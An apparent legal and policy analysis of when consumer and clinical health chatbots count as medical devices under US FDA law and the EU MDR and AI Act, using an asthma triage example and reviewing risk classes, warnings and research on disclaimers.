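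A chatbot that only reads typed symptoms could meet the criteria on images and medical information, because the FDA counts symptoms as medical information. Uploads would make the criteria harder to meet. The agency treats any picture as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if someone took it on a phone for another reason. It also counts repeated glucose readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern.

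Consumer chatbots cannot meet the criterion about health care professionals. The FDA uses the term for people who hold a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, such as doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The person with asthma holds none of these, so improving the chatbot's accuracy or explanations would not help it meet the criterion. The FDA's guidance concludes that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". One of its examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

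That conclusion goes a little further than the exception itself, because a product that doesn't qualify for the exception must still meet the definition in section 201(h) to be a device. For example, a chatbot that recommends a bedtime to a patient may not meet the definition, since its recommendation probably isn't about disease. For recommendations about a particular person's illness, though, the exception and the definition will usually lead to the same result. The guidance also isn't binding on courts or companies.

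Treating clinicians and patients differently makes sense if the aim is to have someone who can catch mistakes. A doctor who reads "this patient can wait until Monday" can check it against the patient's breathing rate and inhaler history. A patient who is alone and short of breath on a Friday evening probably can't.

The FDA often uses "enforcement discretion", which means it doesn't intend to enforce the requirements for a product even though the product is legally a device. An earlier draft of the clinical decision support guidance included a table that put some software for patients and caregivers in this category. The agency dropped the table from the 2022 version and referred readers to its other policies, according to Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023).

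Under those policies, the FDA concentrates on functions that could put a patient at risk if they went wrong. It exercises enforcement discretion over others, such as an app that teaches people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" for managing anxiety. The version of its policy on device software functions issued by the FDA (2019) extends this discretion to some simple symptom questionnaires, including ones that suggest what kind of health care facility a user should go to, which complicates the asthma case.

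The policy doesn't commit the FDA to treating a chatbot like a questionnaire, although a chatbot company could argue that its product does the same job. A questionnaire gives everyone the same questions and a limited set of answers, so its developer can check every route through it, which nobody can do for a chatbot that accepts any wording. The risk to someone whose asthma is getting worse is a reason for the FDA to treat the two differently.

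### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) software and its guidance on general wellness products without first asking for public comment. It reissued the CDS guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

The main change to the CDS guidance concerns software that gives a professional one recommendation instead of a list. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device. It still does, but it now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, it wouldn't enforce them for a program that suggests one antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

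The FDA hasn't explained how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate, as lawyers noted in *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026). Enforcement discretion is also less secure than an exemption, because the FDA can withdraw it. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unclear why the agency hadn't widened its reading of the criterion instead, since developers would have been in the same position.

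The new policy is narrower for urgent decisions. The FDA will leave alone software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not a version that predicts trouble within 24 hours. It draws the same line between chronic back pain and acute back pain after an injury. It reasons that a professional under time pressure can't properly review the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to accept the computer's suggestion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, says that both urgent uses fail the criterion on independent review.

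The FDA's examples of clinical decision support that can fall outside the device definition include software that gives a clinic doctor a list of approved asthma treatments. But software that tells a telephone nurse whether a breathless caller needs care tonight supports an urgent decision, so it would probably remain a device that the FDA wants to oversee, even though its user is a health professional.

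The wellness guidance covers low-risk products for general health. In an earlier warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable monitor, the FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing disease. It now accepts that a wearable that estimates blood pressure, oxygen or glucose without piercing the skin can be a wellness product if the readings are solely for wellness and the product meets further conditions.

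To stay in the wellness category, a product may not refer to specific diseases or prompt specific clinical action. It may tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful, but not that a reading is abnormal. By this standard, it couldn't say "your asthma is getting worse, be seen tonight." A user whose asthma is getting worse needs that message, but a company that wanted to stay in the category would have a reason to give the general suggestion instead.

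Lawyers disagree about how much these changes matter. Gonzalez and Newberger saw a push towards deregulation and asked whether the agency had to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) called the CDS revision helpful but not a fundamental shift. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the policy on written radiology findings "opens the door for many LLM use cases".

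These views are compatible because the effect depends on who uses the product. Companies that sell language models to clinicians gained much more regulatory leeway, as did companies that sell wearables. But the FDA's interpretation of the definition did not change for chatbots that tell patients what to do about an illness.

### Answers that resemble a device's

General-purpose models can give the kind of advice that the FDA regulates even when instructed not to. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, told two popular models to stay within the agency's criteria and tried to induce them to give decision support that would need FDA authorisation. The models readily gave device-like support across a range of clinical scenarios.

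The researchers were trying to provoke these answers, so the result shows that the answers were easy to obtain but doesn't measure how often ordinary users received them. The models are also several generations old, and current ones may follow such instructions better.

A model's answers also have limited legal significance, because they show what it can do, whereas section 201(h) depends on what someone intends it to do. An answer that breaks the company's own instructions is in one sense evidence that the company didn't want it. That defence weakens once the company knows that its instructions don't work and continues to offer the product unchanged, because the FDA can add that knowledge to the other evidence of intent.

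### ChatGPT Health

The evidence on whether a chatbot is a medical device can be mixed, as it is for ChatGPT Health. OpenAI introduced it as a separate space within ChatGPT, at first for a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users could connect wellness apps and, in the United States, their medical records. OpenAI suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance options.

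OpenAI said ChatGPT Health would support medical care without replacing it, and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Its fine print extends this to "any health condition", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*. These phrases closely follow section 201(h) but omit mitigation and prevention.

Other parts of the announcement suggest the opposite. OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians, who commented on the model's answers over 600,000 times. The company said their work shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and that it evaluates the model partly on whether the model escalates care appropriately. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reported that the marketing material showed users asking how to relieve symptoms. A reasonable person could conclude that OpenAI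 expects sick people to ask what to do and has designed the product to answer them.

The FDA wouldn't have to reach one verdict on the whole product. It applies the device definition to each software function, and when a product mixes device functions with others, it assesses the safety and effectiveness of the device functions. That approach would divide ChatGPT Health roughly as follows:

| Function | Likely position |
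|---|---|
| Comparing insurance options | Not a device, because the purpose isn't medical |
| Suggesting a workout for general fitness | Not a device, because it encourages a healthy lifestyle |
| Explaining a test result before an appointment | Uncertain: general explanation may fall outside the definition, but interpreting one patient's result comes closer to diagnosis |
| Telling someone with symptoms how soon to seek care | A good case for device status, though the FDA might use discretion |

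The last row is a judgement about the evidence, not an FDA finding. The disclaimer supports OpenAI, but the design work on urgency concerns the function at issue, and courts have disregarded disclaimers before. In deciding whether to exercise enforcement discretion, the FDA would have to weigh its lenient policy on symptom questionnaires against the risk of bad advice, including the undertriage that Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

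OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Health doesn't mention the FDA or give a legal basis for selling the product without authorisation. The Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, so ChatGPT Health apparently became available without device review. At least one company has chosen to deal with the regulator. The Congressional Research Service also reported that the FDA gave RecovryAI's clinical application for patients a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026. The designation offers closer contact with the agency and faster review, but it isn't permission to sell.

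### The three asthma messages

Under American law, whether a chatbot is a medical device is settled before any user types a message. The definition of a device applies to an article, and the regulation on intent applies to whoever is legally responsible for the article's labelling. The chatbot's status is therefore the same whether a user gives the plain facts of a medical problem, adds that a friend says it is nothing, or asks only whether to wait until Monday, even though the first message looks like a request for a diagnosis and the last looks almost like a question about scheduling.

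The same foundation model could sit behind all of these imaginary products, and in each case the answer is the same for all three messages:

| Product | Is it likely to be a device? |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot with no health claims or features | Probably not, unless knowledge of medical use is enough |
| A consumer health chatbot designed to advise on urgency | Quite possibly, with enforcement uncertain |
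| An app sold to tell people with asthma whether they need urgent care | Yes, because of its claims |
| A tool that lists asthma treatments for clinic doctors | No, if it meets all four CDS criteria |
| A tool that tells telephone nurses which callers need care tonight | Yes, because the decision is urgent |

In the laughing-gas case, the court said that a buyer's intent could be relevant only as evidence of the seller's intent, and the same would apply to a user's choice of words. A general chatbot therefore doesn't become a device for one reply because a user has described an asthma attack. The company selling the asthma app also can't argue that the question about Monday fell outside the app's intended use because the user never asked for a medical opinion.

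Conversations can still bear on intended use when there are many of them. A company might learn from its logs that thousands of people ask its chatbot whether their breathing problems can wait, and under the regulation a product's intended uses can change after it goes on sale. Any change would apply to the function as a whole, and so to everyone who uses it, however they phrase the question.

The intended use can also change when the product passes to another company. If a seller intends a product for different uses than its supplier did, the regulation requires the seller to provide labelling for the new uses. A start-up that sells a general model as an asthma adviser is therefore responsible for that use, even if the model's developer never intended it. The FDA likewise said in its 2025 briefing that foundation models may not themselves be medical devices, even when a device relies on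 them.

These distinctions determine which legal duties apply to the reply the person with asthma receives. If they use the asthma app, its manufacturer is responsible for a device, and the FDA can ask for evidence that it gives safe advice. If they type the same words into a general chatbot that isn't a device and it answers "Monday", the company has no such duty under device law, even if both products use the same model.

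## When is a chatbot a medical device in the European Union, and in which risk class?

European regulators also start from a product's purpose, but they may consider less evidence of it than the FDA can. Article 2(12) of the MDR defines intended purpose by the manufacturer's own statements and doesn't mention what the company knows about how people use the product. It therefore gives little support to the argument, still open in the United States, that a company's knowledge of medical use is enough to establish a medical purpose.

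### Five steps to a decision

Under Article 2(1), a device is an article, expressly including software, that its manufacturer intends for one or more "specific medical purposes". These include the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment and alleviation of disease. The American definition doesn't mention prediction or prognosis. Both fit the asthma example, because whether someone can safely wait until Monday depends on what their airways will do over the weekend.

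The member states' regulators meet in the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which publishes advice on borderline products. It revised its advice on software in June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) sets out five steps. For a chatbot that answers the person with asthma, they go as follows:

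1. Is it software? Yes, because it processes input and produces output.
2. Is it an accessory to another device, or does it control one? No.
3. Does it do more than store, transmit or look up data? Yes, it composes a reply.
4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? Yes, if it responds to this person's symptoms. A program that only displays scientific literature or general treatment pathways would drop out here.
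5. Does the manufacturer intend it for a purpose in the definition? That depends on what the company has said.

A general chatbot and a dedicated asthma app get the same answers to the first four questions, so only the fifth distinguishes them. Under the MDCG guidance, the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, doesn't affect whether software is a device, although it does affect the risk class. The guidance isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

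### What the Court of Justice has decided

Two of the court's rulings show how much depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Both interpret the directive that preceded the MDR.

In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), the EU Court of Justice held that an article for investigating "a physiological process" is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose. It added that for software, use in a medical context is not enough. The case concerned a system sold by BioSemi that records electrical activity in the human brain. A competitor asked the German courts to stop the sales because the system wasn't certified as a medical device, and BioSemi replied that it didn't intend the system for medical use. A literal reading of the old definition favoured the competitor, because the line on physiological processes didn't mention medicine. The MDR now includes the requirement in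 its definition, with the phrase "specific medical purposes".

*Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017) concerned a Philips program for intensive care and anaesthesia. One of its functions used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that software with such a function is a medical device as far as that function is concerned, even though it doesn't act directly in or on the human body. Other parts of the software, such as those that only store or transmit data, can fall outside medical device law.

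*Brain Products* helps a company that sells a general chatbot, since people's use of it for medical advice doesn't make it a medical device. A company that adds a health feature is in a weaker position under *Snitem*, because regulators can examine that feature separately, and the fact that it only produces text doesn't exempt it.

### Does a general chatbot need a declared purpose?

On one view, a chatbot without a declared medical purpose isn't a medical device, whatever it tells people. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) say in *Reaching the last mile* that systems such as ChatGPT typically fall outside the MDR because their makers don't intend them for medical purposes and warn users not to rely on them for health advice. They compare two identical wooden sticks, one for an ice lolly and the other for holding down a patient's tongue, of which only the second is a medical device. The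 MDR's preamble supports this view, since it excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

The opposing view is that a chatbot's function makes it a medical device. Gilbert and colleagues took this view early on, in "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices" (*Nature Medicine*, 2023). They argued that chatbots used in patient care come under device law but are too unreliable to win approval. This view is attractive because it follows the patient's experience. Someone who describes two days of worsening breathlessness and reads "you can wait until Monday" has received a judgement about their illness, and the company's terms of use make no difference to them.

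This view fits poorly with the text of the law. *Snitem* supports it less than it appears to. The court examined a function, but Philips had built and sold that function to help clinicians with prescribing, and the court didn't say that a function can be medical against its manufacturer's stated purpose. For a general chatbot marketed without health claims, the first view therefore seems the better reading of the MDR as it stands.

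That changes once the company makes statements about health. Under Article 2(12), promotional statements count towards a product's intended purpose as much as disclaimers do, and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Health contained both. European regulators did not immediately need to weigh one against the other, because OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area from the launch.

Marsfeldt and colleagues also think that an occasional doctor-like reply wouldn't change a chatbot's status, but that repeated ones might show that the company had mischaracterised the product, and could lead regulators to reassess it. They don't say how many replies that would take.

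By 2024 some of those who favoured stricter treatment had shifted their focus to enforcement. Freyer, Gilbert and others argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that language-model applications with a medical purpose were already on the market, and that regulators should apply the existing rules to them. A survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, cited by Marsfeldt and colleagues, supports this complaint. None of the chatbots had approval in the EU, the United States or Australia in September 2024, yet 59% presented themselves as medical experts, often with "Doctor" or "Nurse" in the name or description. It is hard to argue that a chatbot called "Doctor" has no declared medical purpose, so the dispute about general models hardly matters for many of these products.

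### Rule 11 and the worst plausible answer

A chatbot that does count as a device needs a risk class, and most software gets one from Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. The class rises if those decisions could do more damage:

- to IIb, if they may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention;
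- to III, if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.

Software that only monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I, but very little falls there because the MDCG considers that nearly all medical software provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. The MDCG's few class I examples include an app that calculates fertile days and a program that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking.

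The MDCG also offers a table, for illustration only, which it adapted from the work of an international group of regulators:

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The asthma app seems to fall into different classes under the table and under Rule 11 itself. The international group counts triage as driving care, so an app that tells a breathless person how soon to be seen would be in class IIb. Rule 11 bases the class on the harm the decision may cause. At worst, a person told to "wait until Monday" could plausibly die over the weekend, which would put the app in class III.

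A company could make a reasonable case for IIb. The MDCG requires the grave outcome to be reasonably likely, and many people who were told to wait would call for help as their breathing got worse. The company could also cite the MDCG's example of a IIb app that detects an abnormal heartbeat and informs a physician. But a physician assesses what that app finds, while no physician checks the chatbot's advice to the person with asthma. The regulation also outranks the guidance, so class III is the safer assumption. A notified body must take part in either case. The practical difference is that class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, according to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies.

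Changing what the product is for changes the worst plausible result, and the class follows. These products are invented, and the classes are judgements about how the rule would apply:

| Asthma product | Worst plausible result of a wrong answer | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Explains to anyone what asthma is | Not relevant, as it has no medical purpose | Not a device |
| Recommends breathing exercises for people with mild, stable asthma | Symptoms go on longer than necessary | IIa |
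| Recommends changes to daily preventer treatment | A flare-up that needs hospital care | IIb |
| Tells a breathless person whether to be seen tonight | Death | III, or IIb on the MDCG's table |

Rule 11 sets the risk class by how bad the outcome of a wrong answer could be, and hardly at all by how often the product gives one. If one asthma app advises "tonight" for all three messages and another changes its advice when the user mentions a friend's opinion, both are in the same class. Sensitivity to wording therefore has to be assessed later, when the notified body examines the evidence.

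If several parts of the classification rules apply to one device, the strictest determines its class. A company that declared its chatbot fit to answer any health question would therefore have to accept the class for the most dangerous question it intended the chatbot to answer, presumably class III. A company that offers the same chatbot without such a declaration may have no device duties. The MDR thus gives makers of general models a strong reason not to mention medical uses, even if they know that people ask their models about medicine.

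### Small design changes in a stroke chatbot

Most real products lie between a general chatbot and a triage app. Marsfeldt and colleagues tried to determine where the legal boundaries fall for one of them, a chatbot that stroke survivors receive when they leave hospital. It answers health questions, collects questionnaires about recovery and encourages patients to follow their treatment.

Two researchers in human–computer interaction, drawing on earlier work on a stroke chatbot in the Czech Republic, listed the decisions a designer has to make and the options for each. They then assessed every option against the MDR, the EU's data protection law and the AI Act. Four legal scholars reviewed the assessments independently, and the group repeated the process three times until it agreed. A stroke clinician checked the final version for plausibility. The ten design questions, slightly reworded,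 are:

1. Is the chatbot for a particular group of patients or for the general public?
2. What kinds of question should it handle?
3. How directly do its replies guide what the user does?
4. Does it only answer, or does it also offer advice unprompted?
5. What data does it need?
6. Does it answer from a script, from retrieved documents or freely from a language model?
7. What does it do with sensitive details that users volunteer?
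8. What part do the data it collects play in clinical decisions?
9. How does it respond to signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts?
10. When does encouragement become manipulation?

Neither the source of the data nor the technology decides whether a chatbot is a medical device, although a free-running language model makes the later evidence much harder to produce. The team knew of no purely generative model certified under the MDR, but it did find one chatbot in class IIb, Prof. Valmed, which supports diagnostic and treatment decisions by retrieving material from a controlled database. Europe has therefore gone slightly further than the United States, where the FDA had authorised no generative device by September 2026. The tenth question mostly concerns the AI Act, which bans some manipulative systems.

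The third question requires the finest distinctions. A chatbot that tells users a drooping face and a weak arm can indicate a stroke is providing health education. If it says that "if you are experiencing" those symptoms, you may be having a stroke and should seek emergency care, it applies the same knowledge to the user and recommends an action. A chatbot designed to assess symptoms and guide people in this way is performing triage, which indicates a medical purpose. Suggesting that users consult a clinician does not by itself indicate one.

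In another example, a patient asks whether they should take their anticoagulant in the morning. The reply "According to your medical record you are supposed to take anticoagulants at noon" retrieves a fact. The reply "No, you are supposed to take that at noon" corrects the patient's treatment and may support device status. Both replies use the same data, and most patients would do the same thing after reading either. A language model could easily give different replies on different days, or switch between them because the patient phrased the question differently. A designer who relies on this distinction has to control the model's phrasing more tightly than the evidence on wording suggests is possible. The distinction is workable only if, as the team holds, device status depends on the chatbot's overall role and not on single replies.

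The seventh question is tied even more closely to wording. Someone might ask a health-information chatbot, "I'm 35 years old and had an ischemic stroke, is that normal?" The chatbot's status may not change if it ignores the personal details and explains strokes in general, but using them to tailor the answer can indicate a medical purpose. The team concludes that even a chatbot for general information may need oversight under the MDR if it can't reliably keep such details from influencing its replies. A language model computes its reply from the whole message, so its developer can hardly promise that. Yet the team places ChatGPT, which uses personal details freely, outside the MDR. This follows from the emphasis on purpose, but it means a modest health-information service may face more regulatory risk than a general model that gives the same personal answer.

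Safety features can also change a product's status or class. A questionnaire for stroke survivors may ask about suicidal thoughts, and the team considered what the chatbot should do if a patient reports them:

| Response | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Show a standard message with a helpline | Generally doesn't make it a device |
| Alert a clinician automatically | Makes it a device, probably in class IIb |
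| Counsel the patient itself | Possibly class III |

A company that wants to stay outside the MDR therefore has a reason to choose the helpline message, even if an alert would protect patients better. The asthma example has a similar problem. A guardrail that adds the same urgent-care notice to every question about breathing only directs users to care, while one that recognises a dangerous pattern behind the question about Monday has to assess what this user has reported, which makes the product look like a device.

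These are informed opinions about hypothetical designs, and the team warns that regulators may reach different conclusions. The four lawyers rarely disagreed, which is mildly reassuring, but no notified body or authority took part.

### The Commission's plan for Rule 11

Many manufacturers think Rule 11 puts software in classes that are too high. Osborne Clarke reports that an EU evaluation found some "unnecessary up-classification", especially where software contributes only indirectly to a clinical decision. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a general revision of device law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to simplify the rules and cut costs while preserving a high level of patient safety.

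The proposed Rule 11 puts medical software in class I, with exceptions that COCIR reproduces in full. Software is in class III if its output is for a critical situation "with a risk of causing death" or irreversible deterioration. It is in class IIb if its output is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or if it drives care in a critical situation. It is in class IIa if it drives care in a serious situation, informs care in a critical or serious one, or is for a situation that isn't serious.

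Lawyers disagree about what the proposal would do. Gleiss Lutz calls it a fundamental change and expects device software to fall generally into class I. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) also expects some software to move down to class I, but finds the words "serious" and "critical" too open to interpretation. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* instead reads the text as confirming a minimum of class IIa for almost all medical software. COCIR also reads it this way, and the wording supports them. The exceptions cover critical situations, serious situations and situations that are neither, so it is difficult to find any software that would stay in class I.

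COCIR also objects that it is unclear whether the "risk of causing death" has to come from the software's output, the disease or the situation. An acute asthma attack can kill whatever the app's output, so if the disease is enough, every app for acute asthma is in class III. If the risk has to come from the output, the company can argue about how likely a wrong answer is to do harm.

Manufacturers can also manipulate the distinction between driving and informing care, because they write the intended purpose. One company might say that its asthma app "tells you when to get care", and another that its app "helps you understand how urgent your symptoms are". The products could be identical, but the second would have a better chance of being placed in class IIa.

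COCIR would replace this distinction with the question of whether a health professional oversees the output. In a critical situation, software without such oversight would be in class III and software with it in class IIa. An app for the person with asthma would then be in class III, and a tool for a telephone nurse who reviews each answer would be in class IIa. Oversight is easier to check than "drive" or "inform", and it reflects who can catch a mistake. The change would also suit COCIR's members, many of whom sell to hospitals.

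For conditions that aren't serious, COCIR would put software in class I even when no professional is involved, so no notified body would review it. That is risky for a chatbot that accepts free text. Someone whose friend has dismissed their breathlessness as nothing might well turn to an app for minor ailments, and the app would have to detect from their description that the illness isn't minor.

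None of this is law yet, and the current Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June, records broad support among member states but no agreed position, and says Parliament hopes to vote early in 2027. Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*.

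### Devices under the AI Act

A device's class also determines whether it is "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, including the MDR, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. As Taylor Wessing explains, an AI device that must be assessed by a notified body is therefore high-risk, while a self-certified class I device may not be. Under the current Rule 11, almost any chatbot that counts as a medical device will be high-risk.

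In addition to complying with the MDR, its manufacturer will have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on the standards being available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

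Annex III of the AI Act lists further high-risk uses, including emergency healthcare patient triage systems, and the duties for those uses start on 2 December 2027. Whether a consumer asthma app is such a triage system is debatable and again depends on its intended purpose.

The delay matters because the AI Act addresses wording sensitivity more directly than Rule 11 does. The preamble to the 2026 amendment lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and poor robustness among the risks that the high-risk requirements cover. An app that changes its advice from "tonight" to "Monday" because of a friend's opinion illustrates both risks.

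Manufacturers of medical chatbots may never face all of the AI Act's high-risk duties. During the negotiations, Parliament proposed leaving AI devices mainly to the MDR, but the final text made that change only for machinery. It also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties may be limited because a product law already gives equal protection. The Commission's separate device proposal of December 2025 would go further and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. If it passes before August 2028, most of the high-risk regime may never apply directly to medical chatbots. Several member states support this approach, although some want stronger powers to write AI requirements into device law instead.

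These dates make little difference for a general chatbot with no declared medical purpose. Without that purpose, it isn't a device under the MDR and doesn't need a notified body, so Article 6(1) of the AI Act doesn't make it high-risk as a medical product.

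## Can labels, disclaimers and technical limits keep a model within its stated use?

A company that sells a chatbot as a medical device has to tell users what the chatbot is for and what its limits are. It can also design the product to make other uses difficult. Device law prioritises design over warnings, because a warning protects only people who read it, understand it and realise that it applies to them.

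### Directions for a product that accepts any words

Under section 502(f) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device without adequate directions for use and adequate warnings is "misbranded", and selling it is illegal. Under 21 CFR 801.5, directions are adequate if a layperson could follow them and use the device safely for its intended purposes. If a device is safe only under a practitioner's supervision, the company can sell it on prescription, but the labelling must inform the practitioner instead.

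Directions can help users supply the right facts, but they can't stop a chatbot's advice from changing with the user's wording. The maker of a home glucose meter can easily tell users to wash their hands, put a drop of blood on the strip and read the number. The maker of an asthma chatbot could tell users to mention their inhaler and any symptoms at night, but it could hardly tell them not to repeat a friend's opinion or ask about Monday. Even if users obeyed, the company couldn't list every phrase to avoid, because it doesn't know which others change the advice.

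The MDR requires instructions that state the intended purpose and any warnings in terms that lay users can easily understand. Article 7 bans names, pictures and claims that could mislead people about a device's purpose, safety or performance. A company breaks the ban if it suggests a use outside the one assessed, or if it fails to mention a likely risk. If a company had tested its asthma app only on complete, neatly written accounts of symptoms, advertising it with "just tell it how you feel" would arguably mislead people about its performance. But Article 7 covers only devices, so it doesn't apply to a general chatbot with no declared medical purpose, however confident its answers sound.

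A less prominent requirement in Annex I of the MDR fits the problem of wording more closely. Devices for lay people must perform properly despite variation the manufacturer can reasonably anticipate in the user's technique and surroundings. The drafters were probably thinking of physical handling, but the technique for using a chatbot is typing. If that reading is right, repeating a friend's opinion is ordinary variation. An app that changes its advice from "tonight" to "Monday" because of it would then have a design fault, and the manufacturer couldn't blame the user for asking badly.

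### Why warnings come last

Under the MDR, manufacturers must also control the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO 14971, the international standard on managing device risks, describes this as use that the manufacturer didn't intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, if an app recommends breathing exercises to people with mild, stable asthma, someone whose asthma is neither mild nor stable will eventually ask it whether they can wait until Monday to see a doctor.

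The manufacturer can't deal with that person simply by printing "not for emergencies". Annex I sets an order of priority. Manufacturers must first make the design as safe as they can, then add protective measures such as alarms against the remaining risks, and only then turn to warnings and training. ISO 14971 uses the same order, and the FDA recognises the standard. For an asthma app, the options might look like this:

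| Type of control | Example | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | The app asks how often the user needs their inhaler, and a fixed rule sets the urgency | The software records the answer correctly |
| Protective measure | A filter looks for signs of danger and adds an urgent-care notice | The filter recognises the danger in the user's own words |
| Warning | "Not for emergencies" | The user knows that this is an emergency |

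The warning is least effective for the people who most need it. Someone who asks whether they can wait until Monday hasn't concluded that they are in danger, so a notice about emergencies doesn't seem to apply to them. The filter doesn't depend on the user's judgement, but it has to interpret the same message as the model, and the same words may mislead it. For example, ChatGPT Health's suicide helpline banner disappeared when researchers added normal blood results to a patient's message.

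Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and risks. That counts against an app that tells every user to go to hospital.

### Disclaimers have become rare

Until recently, language models often answered medical questions with a reminder that they weren't doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how much less common these reminders had become. They collected 500 questions that people commonly type into search engines and symptom checkers. In early 2025, they asked 17 models released over the previous few years each question three times.

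The one model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Each year's group contains different companies' models, which makes the trend less certain, and most of the 2024 average seems to come from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's own models, from 16.5% of answers for GPT-4 to 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

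The researchers counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not suggestions to consult a physician, so the figures don't show that models have stopped sending people to doctors. They also accessed the models directly, so they didn't count any permanent notice that a company displays in its consumer product.

Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines. Sharma and colleagues find this worrying and recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. This makes sense only if disclaimers change what people do. In an emergency, a disclaimer could distract the user from the instruction to call an ambulance.

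### What users make of a disclaimer

The best experiment on this question, Zhou, Tu and colleagues' *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), randomly divided 500 people into five groups. One group saw only the usual short, generic disclaimer. The other four worked through a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards described the risks either in general or specifically for health, and either with or without an explanation of how the models produce those risks. People in these four groups had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information.

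All participants then looked at the same five scripted health conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered questions about trust. The cards reduced trust in language models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted the models more than the average person who saw the cards did. The health-specific cards had a larger effect than the general ones.

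But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model, which was the team's other goal. Confidence rose among participants who already knew more about AI and fell among those who didn't much enjoy analytical thinking. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with the least understanding of the models trusted them most and felt most confident about when to use them.

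This experiment doesn't show whether the short notice works, because every group saw it at some point. The participants also read prepared conversations and reported their attitudes, and people with real symptoms might behave differently. Few companies would make a customer who is short of breath read several cards first. But if cards that people had to read didn't improve their confidence in this judgement, a line of small print probably won't either.

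Disclaimers may also have the opposite of their intended effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study covering finance, medicine and AI-generated information, found signs that people stop noticing standard disclaimers. Some participants who did notice them saw them as evidence that the system was honest and self-aware, and trusted it more. The study reports this reaction for the AI-generated content but not for the medical content, so it only hints at what might happen with health advice, although the medical content received the highest trust ratings of the three.

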